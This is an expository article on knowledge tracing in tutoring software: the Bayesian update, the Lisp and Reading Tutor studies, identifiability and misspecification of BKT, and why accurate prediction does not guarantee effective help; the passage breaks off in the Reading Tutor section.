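# Inferring a person's hidden mental state in order to help them: what knowledge tracing shows about the limits

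## Helping someone whose mind you cannot observe

Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows from the student's right and wrong answers, updating the estimate after each answer. Tutoring programs have used it since the early 1990s to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. More generally, tutors, software assistants and language models often have to choose how to help a person based on things they cannot observe, such as what that person knows, wants or believes.

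Suppose a student who is learning to program gets an exercise right. She may know the rule it calls for, in which case another exercise on that rule wastes her time, or she may have guessed, in which case moving on leaves her unprepared for later lessons. Her answer is the same either way. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, described an early program built to make this choice, a tutor for the programming language Lisp. It estimated the probability that the student had learned each programming rule, and it set extra exercises until the estimate for every rule in the section was 0.95 or higher. The 25 students in their study did 40 required exercises and an average of 23 extra ones, with the number of extra exercises ranging from 1 to 49.

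### The parts of the problem

The student's knowledge of the rule is a latent state, a property of a person that a system cannot observe and must estimate from behaviour, in this case the student's answer. A model links the state to the answer by giving the probability of each answer in each state. A student who doesn't know the rule may still answer correctly (a guess), and a student who knows it may still make an error (a slip). To help the student, the system must also choose an action. Rollinson and Brunskill, in *From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies*, describe a tutoring system as a student model plus a policy that uses the model to fit the teaching to the student.

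Bayes' rule turns an answer into a new estimate. For a right answer it reads:

P(knows | right) = P(knows) × P(right | knows) ÷ P(right)

Suppose the tutor starts with an estimate of 0.5 that the student knows the skill, the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2. The probability that the student knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the student doesn't know it but guesses correctly is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A right answer therefore raises the estimate to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. If the question were true-or-false, with a guess rate of 0.5, the same answer would raise the estimate only to about 0.64. The program's decision therefore depends on the guess rate as well as on the student, and somebody has to find out that rate.

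Students also learn while they practise, so the state moves. The usual way to describe this is a hidden Markov model. It has a hidden state that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities, and at each step it produces something observable. With two states and no forgetting, the picture is this:

```
                    learns the skill
  DOES NOT KNOW  ----------------------->  KNOWS
        |                                    |
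        v                                    v
  wrong answer,                        right answer,
  or right by a guess                  or wrong by a slip
```

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), the standard model in the field, has four parameters: the probability that the student knows the skill at the start, the probability of learning it at each exercise, the guess rate and the slip rate. After each answer, BKT uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the student knows the skill, then allows for the chance that the exercise taught it. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two assumptions behind such a model: the next state depends only on the present state, and the answer depends only on the state at that moment. The model therefore gives a student who learned the skill after two exercises the same prospects from then on as one who learned it after thirty.

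### How the parameters are fitted, and how fitting fails

The four numbers usually come from the records of earlier students, through maximum-likelihood fitting, which means choosing the values that make the recorded answers most probable. If three of ten students known to lack a skill answer correctly, the probability of that record is g³ × (1 − g)⁷, where g is the guess rate. This probability is 0.0017 at g = 0.2, 0.0022 at g = 0.3 and 0.0010 at g = 0.5, and it peaks at g = 0.3.

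Nobody knows which students were guessing, so the calculation has to add up the probability of the answers over every possible sequence of hidden states. Most BKT software looks for the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable by alternating two steps. It estimates the hidden states from the current parameter values, then re-estimates the parameters from those states. Pradhan and colleagues object that this yields a single best value for each parameter with no margin of error. A reader therefore can't tell whether the data support a guess rate of 0.3 strongly or hardly at all.

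Fitting a model can fail because more than one set of parameter values fits the data equally well. A model is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would single out one set. Formally, different parameter values must lead to different probability distributions for the observations (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025, *Think before you fit*).

Two imaginary school classes show what happens otherwise. In class A, 80% of the pupils know a skill, the slip rate is 0.3 and the guess rate is 0.2. In class B only 20% know it, the slip rate is zero and the guess rate is 0.5. Ask each pupil one question, and 60% of the answers are right in both classes. Ask two, with no learning in between, and in both classes 40% of pupils get both right, 40% get one and 20% get neither. A million pupils would not separate the two accounts, although class A needs little teaching and class B needs a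 great deal. A third question does separate them:

| Right answers out of three | Class A (80% know) | Class B (20% know) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| One | 22.8% | 30.0% |
| Two | 37.2% | 30.0% |
| Three | 27.6% | 30.0% |

Recording three answers per pupil instead of two solved the problem. Adding more pupils with two answers each would not have helped.

Even with three questions, a teacher with one class of 30 pupils could not reliably tell whether it is like A or B. She should expect about eleven pupils with exactly two right answers if it is like A and nine if it is like B, but chance alone moves such a count by two or three. The model's parameters are therefore not practically identifiable from her data, meaning that the finite, noisy data she collected do not determine them closely enough to use. The precision needed depends on the purpose, and *A Systematic Computational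 Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability still has no universally accepted mathematical definition. Preston and colleagues recommend a simple check, which is to generate artificial data from known parameter values and see whether the fitting procedure recovers those values from the data alone.

The remaining failure is misspecification, a mismatch between the form of a model and the process that produced the data. Suppose half of a class learns a skill at the first exercise and the other half never learns it from exercises. A model with one learning probability for everybody, fitted to the first exercise, estimates that probability as 0.5. It then predicts that 97% of the class will know the skill after five exercises, when the true figure is still 50%. Data from more pupils would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise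 but would not correct the prediction.

Corbett and Anderson suspected a similar problem in their own tutor. If the program really brought everyone to mastery, quiz scores should not depend on how many exercises a student had needed to get there. In a first evaluation, students who had needed more exercises did worse on the quiz, with a correlation of −0.52. Corbett and Anderson then revised the rules and let the four parameters differ from rule to rule. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the exercises rose from 0.47 to 0.71, but the correlation between exercises needed and quiz score was still −0.44. They thought the most likely cause was that all students shared the same parameters, so that fast learners practised too long and slow learners stopped too soon. When they fitted the stronger and weaker quiz-takers separately, the stronger group's estimates were about 30%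 higher for initial knowledge and 10% higher for learning. They acknowledged that the tutor might not be at fault, since the quiz used a different coding environment and study habits could affect both the number of exercises needed and the quiz score.

### Prediction, estimation and help

The Lisp tutor got much better at predicting students' answers, but the quiz evidence suggests that its decisions about when to stop hardly improved. This gap matters because researchers mostly measure prediction. Nobody can directly check an estimate of a student's latent state, and Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing*, call predicting performance the most popular way to evaluate such estimates.

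The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two answers that turn out right, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that turn out wrong. The right answer has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, halving all four would leave it at 0.75, but a tutor that moves students on at 0.5 would then move nobody on.

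A model can reach a respectable AUC without estimating the student's state, because some questions are harder than others. A model that predicts from difficulty alone makes the same guess for every learner on a given question. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) treats such a model as a strong baseline and credits other models only with their gain over it.

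A higher AUC also does not settle when a student should stop practicing. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) ran six models on the same records and measured how often students would advance under each. On data from ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform, BKT had an AUC of 0.567 and a neural network had 0.750. With the cutoff at 0.80, students would have advanced in 88.9% of cases under BKT and 11.3% under the network. Part of the reason is that BKT outputs the probability that the student knows the skill, while the network outputs the probability that the next answer will be right. On records from an Australian database course, the order was reversed, with everyone advancing under the network and two thirds under BKT. The records contain answers but no direct measure of knowledge, so they cannot show which decisions were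 correct.

In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) use a small formal model to show why even perfect prediction could be a poor guide to helping. In one version of their example, a student stays at college only if she has grasped calculus and has enough time to study. Each condition fails independently with probability 1/4. The college can fix either one, and each fix costs half the value of a student who stays.

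A perfect forecast identifies the 7 in 16 students who will leave, but not why they will leave. Tutoring keeps such a student only if calculus was the sole problem, which is true for 3 in 7 of them. Covering the cost of tutoring would require one half, so the best policy is to do nothing, and the forecast has no value. A calculus test predicts leaving less well, but 3 in 4 of the students who fail it have enough time and will stay if tutored, so tutoring them is worth the cost. In this model, prediction is enough only when one action determines the outcome.

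The closest thing to a field test is a statewide system in Wisconsin that scored middle-school students by their risk of not finishing high school. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the scores were accurate. Nearly 97% of students marked low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those marked high-risk. To see whether the high-risk label helped students, they compared those just on either side of the cutoff. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the true effect may have been zero. One plausible reason is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to act on the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded how schools responded,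 which makes the weak result hard to explain.

### Three questions, and why to start with students

Predicting what a person will do, estimating the state behind it and helping the person are therefore three separate achievements, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For any system that acts on a latent state it is worth asking:

1. Can the data fix the latent state, or would quite different states produce the same behaviour?
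2. Do the fitted quantities mean what their names say? A "guess rate" is only the number that made the records most probable, and in a misspecified model it may absorb something other than guessing.
3. Do the tests measure help, or only prediction?

Knowledge tracing is a good place to try these questions first because it is about as favourable a case as one could hope for. The state is narrow: one skill, which in the standard model a student either has or lacks. Data are plentiful. The public dataset EdNet, as *DKT2* (2025) describes it, holds over 130 million interactions from about 780,000 students of a Korean tutoring service. (Any single estimate rests on far less. In one of the datasets that Meng and colleagues used, from a Taiwanese platform, there were 10.8 answers on average for each student and skill.)

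Students later sit exams that the tutoring program did not set. In *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data*, Gao, Leon and colleagues (2024) found that two to five hours of records from a learning program can help predict assessment results months later. One of their three groups was 2,644 pupils who used MATHia, the successor to Cognitive Tutor, and took their state's end-of-year test. An exam score is also behaviour, and guesses and slips affect it too, but it gives researchers a check from outside the program, which they rarely have for a person's goals and beliefs.

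## The Cognitive Tutor: estimating mastery from right and wrong answers

Knowledge tracing grew out of a test of a psychological theory. In 1983 John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building computer tutors for Lisp and for geometry proofs. In *Cognitive Tutors*, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1996) write that they at first aimed mainly to learn how people acquire skills, and only secondarily to get practical results in classrooms. Anderson's theory, ACT, held that a skill consists largely of small if-then rules called production rules. One Lisp rule is roughly that if you need the second item of a list, you take the command that returns a first item and apply it to the list without its first item. If the theory was right, a tutor that got students to practise such rules one by one should teach them to program.

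The ACT Programming Tutor contained several hundred of these rules and could solve every exercise itself. It followed the student's program step by step and tried to match each step to a rule. If no rule matched, it told the student at once and let her try again. The tutor therefore recorded which rule each step called for and whether the student got it right. Even a two-line program could supply eight such observations.

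Most students did well with the early tutors, but some struggled, so Corbett and Anderson added knowledge tracing to help them. The tutor estimated the probability that a student knew each rule and showed these estimates as a row of bars called the "skill meter". A tick appeared beside each rule that had reached 0.95, the threshold for mastery. The calculation was a variation on one that the psychologist Richard Atkinson had published in 1972 for teaching foreign vocabulary.

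BKT is arguably the most widely used model in today's adaptive learning systems, according to Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, list two mathematics programs that use it to estimate mastery: MATHia, the direct descendant of the Pittsburgh tutors, and Lynnette, which teaches equation solving and still uses the 0.95 threshold.

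### The four parameters and the update

Each rule has its own values for the four parameters of BKT: P(L0) for initial knowledge, P(T) for learning at one practice step, P(G) for guessing and P(S) for slipping. Write P(L) for the current estimate that the student knows the rule. After a right answer, Bayes' rule gives:

P(L | right) = P(L) × (1 − P(S)) ÷ [P(L) × (1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L)) × P(G)]

After a wrong answer it gives:

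P(L | wrong) = P(L) × P(S) ÷ [P(L) × P(S) + (1 − P(L)) × (1 − P(G))]

The student may also have learned the rule from the exercise, so the tutor then adds a learning step:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer)) × P(T)

Suppose a rule has P(L0) = 0.36, P(T) = 0.1, P(G) = 0.3 and P(S) = 0.05, and a student, Ana, gets the first exercise right. The probability that she knew the rule and didn't slip is 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.342. The probability that she didn't know it and guessed right is 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.192. These add up to 0.534, so the estimate that she knew the rule rises to 0.342 ÷ 0.534, or 0.64. The learning step then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.36, which brings the estimate to 0.68.

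Another student, Ben, gets the first exercise wrong. The two products are now 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018 and 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448, so his estimate falls to 0.04, and the learning step lifts it to 0.13. If both students answer correctly from then on, Ana reaches mastery after three exercises and Ben after five:

| Exercise | Ana's answer | Estimate for Ana | Ben's answer | Estimate for Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
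| Before the first | | 0.36 | | 0.36 |
| 1 | right | 0.68 | wrong | 0.13 |
| 2 | right | 0.88 | right | 0.40 |
| 3 | right | 0.96 | right | 0.71 |
| 4 | | | right | 0.90 |
| 5 | | | right | 0.97 |

Leaving the learning step aside, a right answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the rule by 0.95 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.2. A wrong answer divides them by 0.7 ÷ 0.05, which is 14. One error therefore more than cancels two right answers, because the assumed slip rate is only 0.05. With a slip rate of 0.3, the same error would divide the odds by only 2.3, and Ben's estimate would fall much less. The estimate thus depends heavily on the fitted values, but several sets of values may explain the same answers equally well, which Pradhan and colleagues call a well-known problem of BKT.

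### What the model assumes

The equations are short because they leave out most of what a teacher would know about a student. They rest on these assumptions:

- Knowledge is all or nothing. An estimate of 0.68 expresses the tutor's uncertainty about whether Ana knows the rule. It doesn't mean that she knows 68% of it.
- Students forget nothing. Once a student has learned a rule, only slips can produce errors.
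- Rules are independent of one another, and the tutor's designers know in advance what they are. Success with one rule does not change the estimate for any other.
- All students share the same four parameters for a given rule.
- An exercise is equally likely to teach the rule whether the student gets it right or wrong.

Since P(T) is the same at every step, the model also implies that anyone who keeps practising will learn the rule sooner or later.

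The all-or-nothing assumption simplifies ACT, the theory behind the tutor, in which knowledge gains strength with practice and weak knowledge leads to slips. Under ACT, a student who has just learned a rule should slip more often than one who has used it for weeks, but BKT gives both the same slip rate.

The assumption that designers know the skills in advance caused problems in algebra. In *Modeling Student Knowledge*, Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) describe a lesson in which students used a formula to find a cannonball's height at a given time. Each problem asked for this more than once, and the designers treated every occasion as practice of the same rule. Fitting the data with a single rule gave a learning probability of 0.44. Fitting the occasions separately gave 0.22 for the first one in each problem and 0.94 for the second, when a student could repeat what she had just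 done. The combined figure was twice the rate at which students were learning the skill that mattered, so a tutor using it would have raised its estimates of mastery too fast.

Pelánek (2017), in *Bayesian knowledge tracing, logistic models, and beyond*, notes that splitting skills more finely may make a model more precise but leaves fewer data for each skill, which makes the parameter estimates less consistent.

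Researchers have since relaxed most of these assumptions. Pradhan and colleagues list versions of BKT that add forgetting, give each question its own guess and slip rates, or account for the tutor's help. Working systems can be much simpler. Xia and colleagues report that Lynnette's default settings use the same four values for every skill: 0.25 for initial knowledge, 0.2 for learning, 0.2 for guessing and 0.1 for slipping.

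### Checking the estimates against tests

If the tutor's estimates are right, they should predict how students do on a test without its help. A single step on such a test has this probability of being right:

P(right step) = P(L) × (1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L)) × P(G)

Corbett and his colleagues estimated the chance of completing a whole exercise without an error by multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right, as the independence assumption allows. With the guess and slip rates from the example above, a student whose estimated probability of mastery is exactly 0.95 for every rule has a 92% chance of getting any one step right, but only about a 50% chance of completing an eight-step exercise without an error.

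The first sign of a problem came in the 1992 study, where students who had needed more exercises to reach mastery did worse on the quiz. Corbett and Anderson then refitted the parameters to those same students' answers. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy inside the tutor rose to 0.90, but the final estimates still had no reliable relation to quiz scores. This was partly because every student had passed 0.95 on every rule, so the estimates could barely differ. But the researchers also calculated what the estimates would have been from the required exercises alone, without the extra practice. Those estimates did correlate with quiz scores, at 0.43, so the extra practice had not removed the differences between students as it should have.

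In *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling*, Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994) traced this pattern to the shared parameters. The tutor uses the average learning rate for everyone, so it underestimates fast learners and overestimates slow ones. Differences in slip rates bias the estimates in the same direction, while differences in guess rates bias them in the opposite direction.

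One student gives too few answers to fit four parameters for every rule. The 1994 version of the tutor therefore kept the group's values and gave each student four weights, one for each kind of parameter. It multiplied the odds of each parameter by the student's weight for that kind and converted the result back into a probability. For example, a weight of 2 changes a learning probability of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) to 0.18 (odds of 2 to 9). The tutor set the weights from the number of errors the student had made in the required exercises so far.

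Twenty paid college students who were new to Lisp worked through six sections with this version and took three tests. The second test mattered most because it covered only sections that students had practised to mastery. In an earlier study, the standard model's predictions had not distinguished stronger from weaker students at all under those conditions. With the weights, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.31, which could easily be chance with 20 students. The number of errors each student made in the tutor predicted scores better, with a correlation of −0.63.

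A larger set of results comes from a series of studies that Corbett and Anderson published in 1995. In the last of them, 25 students worked through five sections, again with individual weights. They did 38 required exercises and an average of 29 extra ones. The results of the two studies look like this:

| Test | Actual score | Predicted score | Correlation across students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
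| 1994 study, test 1 | 92% | 91% | 0.01 |
| 1994 study, test 2 | 76% | 87% | 0.31 |
| 1994 study, test 3 | 66% | 75% | 0.81 |
| 1995 study, test 1 | 88% | 94% | 0.24 |
| 1995 study, test 2 | 81% | 89% | 0.36 |
| 1995 study, test 3 | 81% | 86% | 0.66 |

The 0.81 overstates the benefit of the weights, because that test included a section in which everyone did a fixed set of exercises, and the standard model also did well in such cases. The 0.66 is better evidence, since those students had practised to mastery throughout. The weights made the model somewhat sensitive to differences between students, but it still overestimated the average score on five of the six tests.

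The 1995 study also had a comparison group of 21 students who did only the 38 required exercises. In that group, 24% scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 56% of the students who practised to mastery. This is good evidence that the extra exercises helped, but weaker evidence that the estimates did, because the mastery group did far more practice. A third group given the same amount of extra practice, assigned without using the estimates, would have separated the two effects.

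The 1994 study and two later ones examined several explanations for why the predictions were too high. The students who did worst on the test spent the most time on it, which suggests they had not stopped trying. Forgetting does not seem to explain the gap either, because the time since students had practised a rule made no difference to how far they fell short of the predictions. Inside the tutor, the model slightly underestimated students on their final exercises, so its predictions were not already too high there.

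The researchers concluded that some students were learning rules that worked only in the tutor. The tutor dropped each rule from practice once a student had mastered it, so later exercises in a section used fewer and fewer rules and became easier to guess. A student could even learn to use whichever command had no tick in the skill meter yet, in which case displaying the estimates helped make them wrong.

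Students who knew few facts about Lisp seemed most prone to this. The lower a student scored on a test of these facts, the more the model tended to overestimate her, with a correlation of −0.63. When the researchers added the fact scores to the model, the correlation between its predictions and scores on the final test rose from 0.57 to 0.81 in a group of 16 students.

Corbett and colleagues then compared 18 students who used the standard tutor with 21 who used a version that also explained the relevant facts about data and commands as they worked. Both groups practised until the tutor rated them as having mastered every rule, and both needed about 39 exercises. On the test that covered this material, the standard group averaged 86% and the group given explanations averaged 96%. Half of the standard group scored 90% or more, compared with nine in ten of the other group. The tutor had rated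 the two groups as equally ready, so its estimate was missing something that mattered on the test.

### Choosing when to stop

A higher mastery threshold makes the tutor less likely to stop practice too early but more likely to waste students' time. Suppose 20 students each have an estimate of 0.95. If the estimates are right, 19 of them know the rule and one doesn't, so another round of exercises wastes the time of 19 students to give one another chance to learn. At 0.80, the same round would waste the time of 16 and give four another chance. The best threshold depends on how much time an extra exercise takes and how much a missing skill would hurt the student later, which an estimate of the student's knowledge doesn't measure.

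In the example above, a threshold of 0.85 would let Ana stop after two right answers, 0.95 after three and 0.98 after four. Changing the threshold can't correct for shared parameters, because a higher one gives slow learners more of the practice they need but also gives fast learners more unnecessary practice.

Meng and colleagues wrote the trade-off as a formula. They scored each threshold by the share of right answers in the five exercises after a student passes it, minus a penalty for the practice needed to get there and another for students who never do. They tried 30 combinations of penalties, and no single threshold was best for all of them. For BKT the choice often made little difference. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed later accuracy by no more than half a percentage point on any of four datasets. The data were records of past practice, so the thresholds did not change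 how many exercises any student did. Meng and colleagues point out that a strict threshold can look good because only the stronger students pass it.

Both errors can occur in the same class. Xia and colleagues examined the records of 164 middle-school students solving equations. On simple division, students averaged 15.4 steps, about half of them after reaching mastery. On combining terms that contain the unknown, they averaged fewer than one step, and only 6.7% reached mastery. An equation requires several skills, so a student may have to repeat a skill she has mastered to reach one she hasn't.

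When the tutors moved into schools, the timetable limited how far any mastery threshold could determine when students moved on. Teachers were at first unwilling to let students advance at their own pace, according to Anderson and colleagues. By the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 American schools were using the mathematics tutors, typically for two class periods a week. To get most students through the curriculum, the designers set a maximum number of problems for each section. A student "graduated" from a section by mastering every skill in it, and was "promoted" if she reached the maximum first. At the project's main high school in Pittsburgh, an average of 18% of students graduated from each section and 82% were promoted.

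## The Reading Tutor: equal predictions, different estimates of knowledge

The Reading Tutor, a program from Project LISTEN at Carnegie Mellon University, listened to children reading aloud. A speech recogniser marked each word right or wrong, and knowledge tracing used the marks to estimate whether the child could read that word. If the estimate was too low, the tutor displayed some instruction. But the recogniser often accepted misread words. BKT has no parameter for recogniser errors, so these errors pushed its estimated guess rate above one half.

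In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) concluded that marks like these could not determine what a child knows, however many the tutor collected. Part of their argument was wrong, and other researchers took about ten years to work out which part, but the problem Beck and Chang had seen in their data was real.

### Three models with the same average curve

Beck and Chang compared three hypothetical sets of BKT parameters, all with P(T) = 0.1 and P(S) = 0.05. In the first, more than half of the students know the skill at the start, and those who don't know it never guess correctly. The second uses the values from the example of Ana and Ben, P(L0) = 0.36 and P(G) = 0.3. In the third, which resembles the Reading Tutor, almost no students know the skill at the start, but the guess rate is 0.53. At each exercise, all three sets predict the same share of correct answers.

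The reason is visible in a formula that van de Sande derived in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (2013). At the start, a share 1 − P(L0) of the students don't know the skill. Each exercise teaches it to a fraction P(T) of those who still lack it, so the share who don't know it at exercise n is:

(1 − P(L0)) × (1 − P(T))ⁿ⁻¹

Students who know the skill answer correctly with probability 1 − P(S). For the others the probability is P(G), which is lower by 1 − P(S) − P(G). The average accuracy at exercise n is therefore the accuracy of those who know the skill, minus this difference multiplied by the share who don't:

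average accuracy = 1 − P(S) − A × (1 − P(T))ⁿ⁻¹

where A = (1 − P(S) − P(G)) × (1 − P(L0))

Initial knowledge and guessing enter the formula only through A. A higher guess rate makes A smaller and lower initial knowledge makes it larger, so one can offset the other exactly. For any guess rate from 0 to 0.53, some value of P(L0) gives the same curve.

| | No guessing | Moderate guessing | Heavy guessing |
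| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(L0) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| P(G) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| A | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Average accuracy at exercise 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Average accuracy at exercise 10 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Students who know the skill at exercise 10 | 83% | 75% | 62% |
| Exercises until 95% of students know it | 21 | 25 | 29 |

An average curve can thus determine three numbers, P(S), P(T) and A, but BKT has four parameters. Cole (2019), in *Parameter redundancy and identifiability in hidden Markov models*, calls a model "parameter redundant" if it can be rewritten with fewer parameters, as the average curve can.

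A course designer might use the last row of the table to decide how many exercises to write. Beck and Chang gave 24 exercises for the model without guessing and 32 for the one with heavy guessing, but their parameters imply 21 and 29, which is also a gap of eight.

### What the average leaves out

A tutor works from one student's answers in order, not from an average curve, and the three models give different predictions for those answers from the second one onwards. Suppose a student gets the first exercise right. In the model without guessing, she must know the skill, so the predicted probability that she gets the next exercise right is 0.95. With moderate guessing it is 0.74, and with heavy guessing it is 0.58. If she gets the first exercise wrong, the three predictions are 0.15, 0.39 and 0.57.

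The models also lead to different decisions. If a student gets every answer right, the estimate reaches the mastery threshold of 0.95 after one answer in the model without guessing, three in the model with moderate guessing, and eight in the model with heavy guessing.

These differences would show up in ordinary records. Out of 1,000 students, the models expect the following numbers to produce each pair of first answers:

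| First two answers | No guessing | Moderate guessing | Heavy guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, right | 505 | 395 | 309 |
| Right, wrong | 27 | 139 | 225 |
| Wrong, right | 68 | 181 | 267 |
| Wrong, wrong | 400 | 285 | 199 |

In every column, about 53% of the first answers and 57% or 58% of the second are right, so a researcher who kept only those percentages could not tell the models apart. Keeping each student's two answers together would make this possible with a fairly small group. Among 40 students, the model without guessing predicts that about one will answer right and then wrong, while the model with heavy guessing predicts nine.

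Some researchers did in effect keep only the percentages. Least-squares fitting of BKT, which Corbett and Anderson used in 1995, finds the parameters that bring the model's predictions closest to the observed accuracy at each exercise. According to van de Sande, with many students this amounts to fitting the average curve, which cannot determine the fourth parameter. He recommends maximum-likelihood fitting instead, because it uses the probability of each student's whole sequence of answers and so keeps the information that averaging discards.

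He also gives a short argument for why sequences separate P(L0) from P(G). Write D for the probability that the student does not know the skill. Combining Bayes' rule with the learning step gives these updates:

after a right answer: new D = (1 − P(T)) × D × P(G) ÷ P(right)

after a wrong answer: new D = (1 − P(T)) × D × (1 − P(G)) ÷ P(wrong)

The model's equations multiply the probability that the student does not know the skill by the guess rate, P(G), after a right answer and by one minus P(G) after a wrong one. Changing the other parameters to offset a change in P(G) in one equation would leave its effect visible in the other. He concludes that the model needs all four parameters as long as the records contain both right and wrong answers.

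### When sequences determine the parameters

This did not settle the matter for people who used the model. Gweon, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning*, still described the identifiability problem as poorly understood, and mentioned it alongside the problem of degenerate parameter values. A year later, two papers at the same conference addressed identifiability: Feng's *Identifiability of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (2017) and Doroudi and Brunskill's *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2017). Doroudi and Brunskill used an existing result on hidden Markov models to prove that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters, and showed that what Beck and Chang had found was not an identifiability problem.

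Three answers in a row are enough to show how such a result works. The students fall into two groups: those who knew the skill at the second exercise and those who didn't. Within each group, the three answers are independent, because in the model the past affects the future only through the present state. Each answer is a noisy test of which group a student belongs to. A 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal implies that three such tests determine the sizes of the two groups and the accuracy of each test, provided that neither group is empty and each test is at least slightly informative.

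From there one can read off the parameters. The second answer gives the guess and slip rates. The third shows how often students who lacked the skill at the second exercise had learned it by the next, which gives P(T), and the group sizes then give P(L0). For BKT the argument needs these conditions:

- P(L0) is above 0 and below 1, so that students differ at the start.
- P(T) is below 1, so that a single exercise doesn't teach everyone.
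- P(G) + P(S) is not equal to 1. If it were, students who knew the skill and students who didn't would be right equally often, and their answers would carry no information about knowledge.
- There are at least three answers per student, from many students with the same parameters.

The mathematics alone doesn't determine which group knows the skill. BKT resolves this by allowing students to move only from not knowing to knowing. If nobody learns during the exercises, we also have to assume that students who know the skill do better.

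Two answers are enough to separate the three models above, but in general they are too few to determine all four parameters. Two answers can form four patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so they give only three independent numbers for four unknowns. Three answers can form eight patterns, which give seven independent numbers.

In *Identifiability of Hidden Markov Models for Learning Trajectories in Cognitive Diagnosis*, Liu, Culpepper and Chen (2023) study the harder case of several skills at once, where researchers may not know in advance which questions require which skills. They start from a 2016 theorem by Bonhomme, Jochmans and Robin, which requires three occasions, a positive probability for every hidden state, and full-rank matrices for both the learning steps and the answers. With one skill, full rank reduces to the conditions on P(T) and on P(G) + P(S) in the list above. Liu, Culpepper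 and Chen also define a weaker property, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions as long as a parameter set picked at random has zero probability of being one.

Their main theorems do not quite fit the usual model of a student, because they assume that the proportion of students in each hidden state stays constant over time. In the usual model students never forget, so they all end up knowing everything. Liu, Culpepper and Chen acknowledge this and note that their conditions are sufficient, so weaker ones may exist. The argument from three answers avoids the problem for a single skill because it does not assume constant proportions.

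Identifiability also assumes that the model is correct. Van de Sande's formula gives BKT an exponential learning curve, in which the gap to final accuracy shrinks by the same fraction at every exercise. He cites a study of physics students whose learning followed a power law, in which that fraction gets smaller over time, even when each student was analyzed separately. If that holds generally, BKT is misspecified, and more data cannot correct it. Doroudi and Brunskill show that fitting a misspecified model can produce semantic degeneracy, in which the best-fitting values contradict the parameters' intended meanings, and that people had confused this with non-identifiability.

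### Identifiable in theory, hard to estimate in practice

The conditions are mild because they exclude only special values, but parameters close to those values are also hard to recover. *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, 2021) shows that, for hidden Markov models, recovering the parameters becomes impossible in general as any one of the standard conditions comes closer to failing.

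The model with heavy guessing is near the borderline because only 1% of its students know the skill at the start. It predicts a right second answer with probability 0.579 after a right answer and 0.572 after a wrong one. It would take the first two answers from roughly 100,000 students for this difference to be twice its standard error. In the model without guessing, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15, and a dozen students would usually be enough. Longer sequences help in the model with heavy guessing because more students learn the skill along the way.

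A very long sequence of answers from one student would not help much, because she learns the skill once and every answer after that gives information only about her slip rate. The software has to pool data from many students to estimate the other parameters, which raises the problem seen in the Lisp tutor, where students did not share the same parameters.

Liu and colleagues simulated test results from known parameters and tried to recover the table of which questions require which skills. All of the simulated tests met their theoretical conditions on that table, but the method's success still varied widely. With three unrelated skills, two rounds of testing and 500 students, it got the whole table right in 99 of 100 trials. With five skills that tended to go together, it did so in only 16 of 100. Increasing the number of students to 2,000 raised this to 35, while adding a third round of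 testing with the original 500 students raised it to 57. Even in the worst case, about 96% of the individual entries were right.

As with the two imaginary classes, another observation of each student was more useful than additional students. What students are asked to do also matters, and *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) studies how designed practice schedules affect whether a model of forgetting is identifiable.

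### Prior beliefs and the Reading Tutor data

To fix this, Beck and Chang gave the software information that was not in the answers. They knew roughly how children learn to read, and some earlier results from the Reading Tutor were absurd. For about 10% of words, the fitted learning rate implied that children mastered the word after seeing it once, and for another 10% it implied that they never would.

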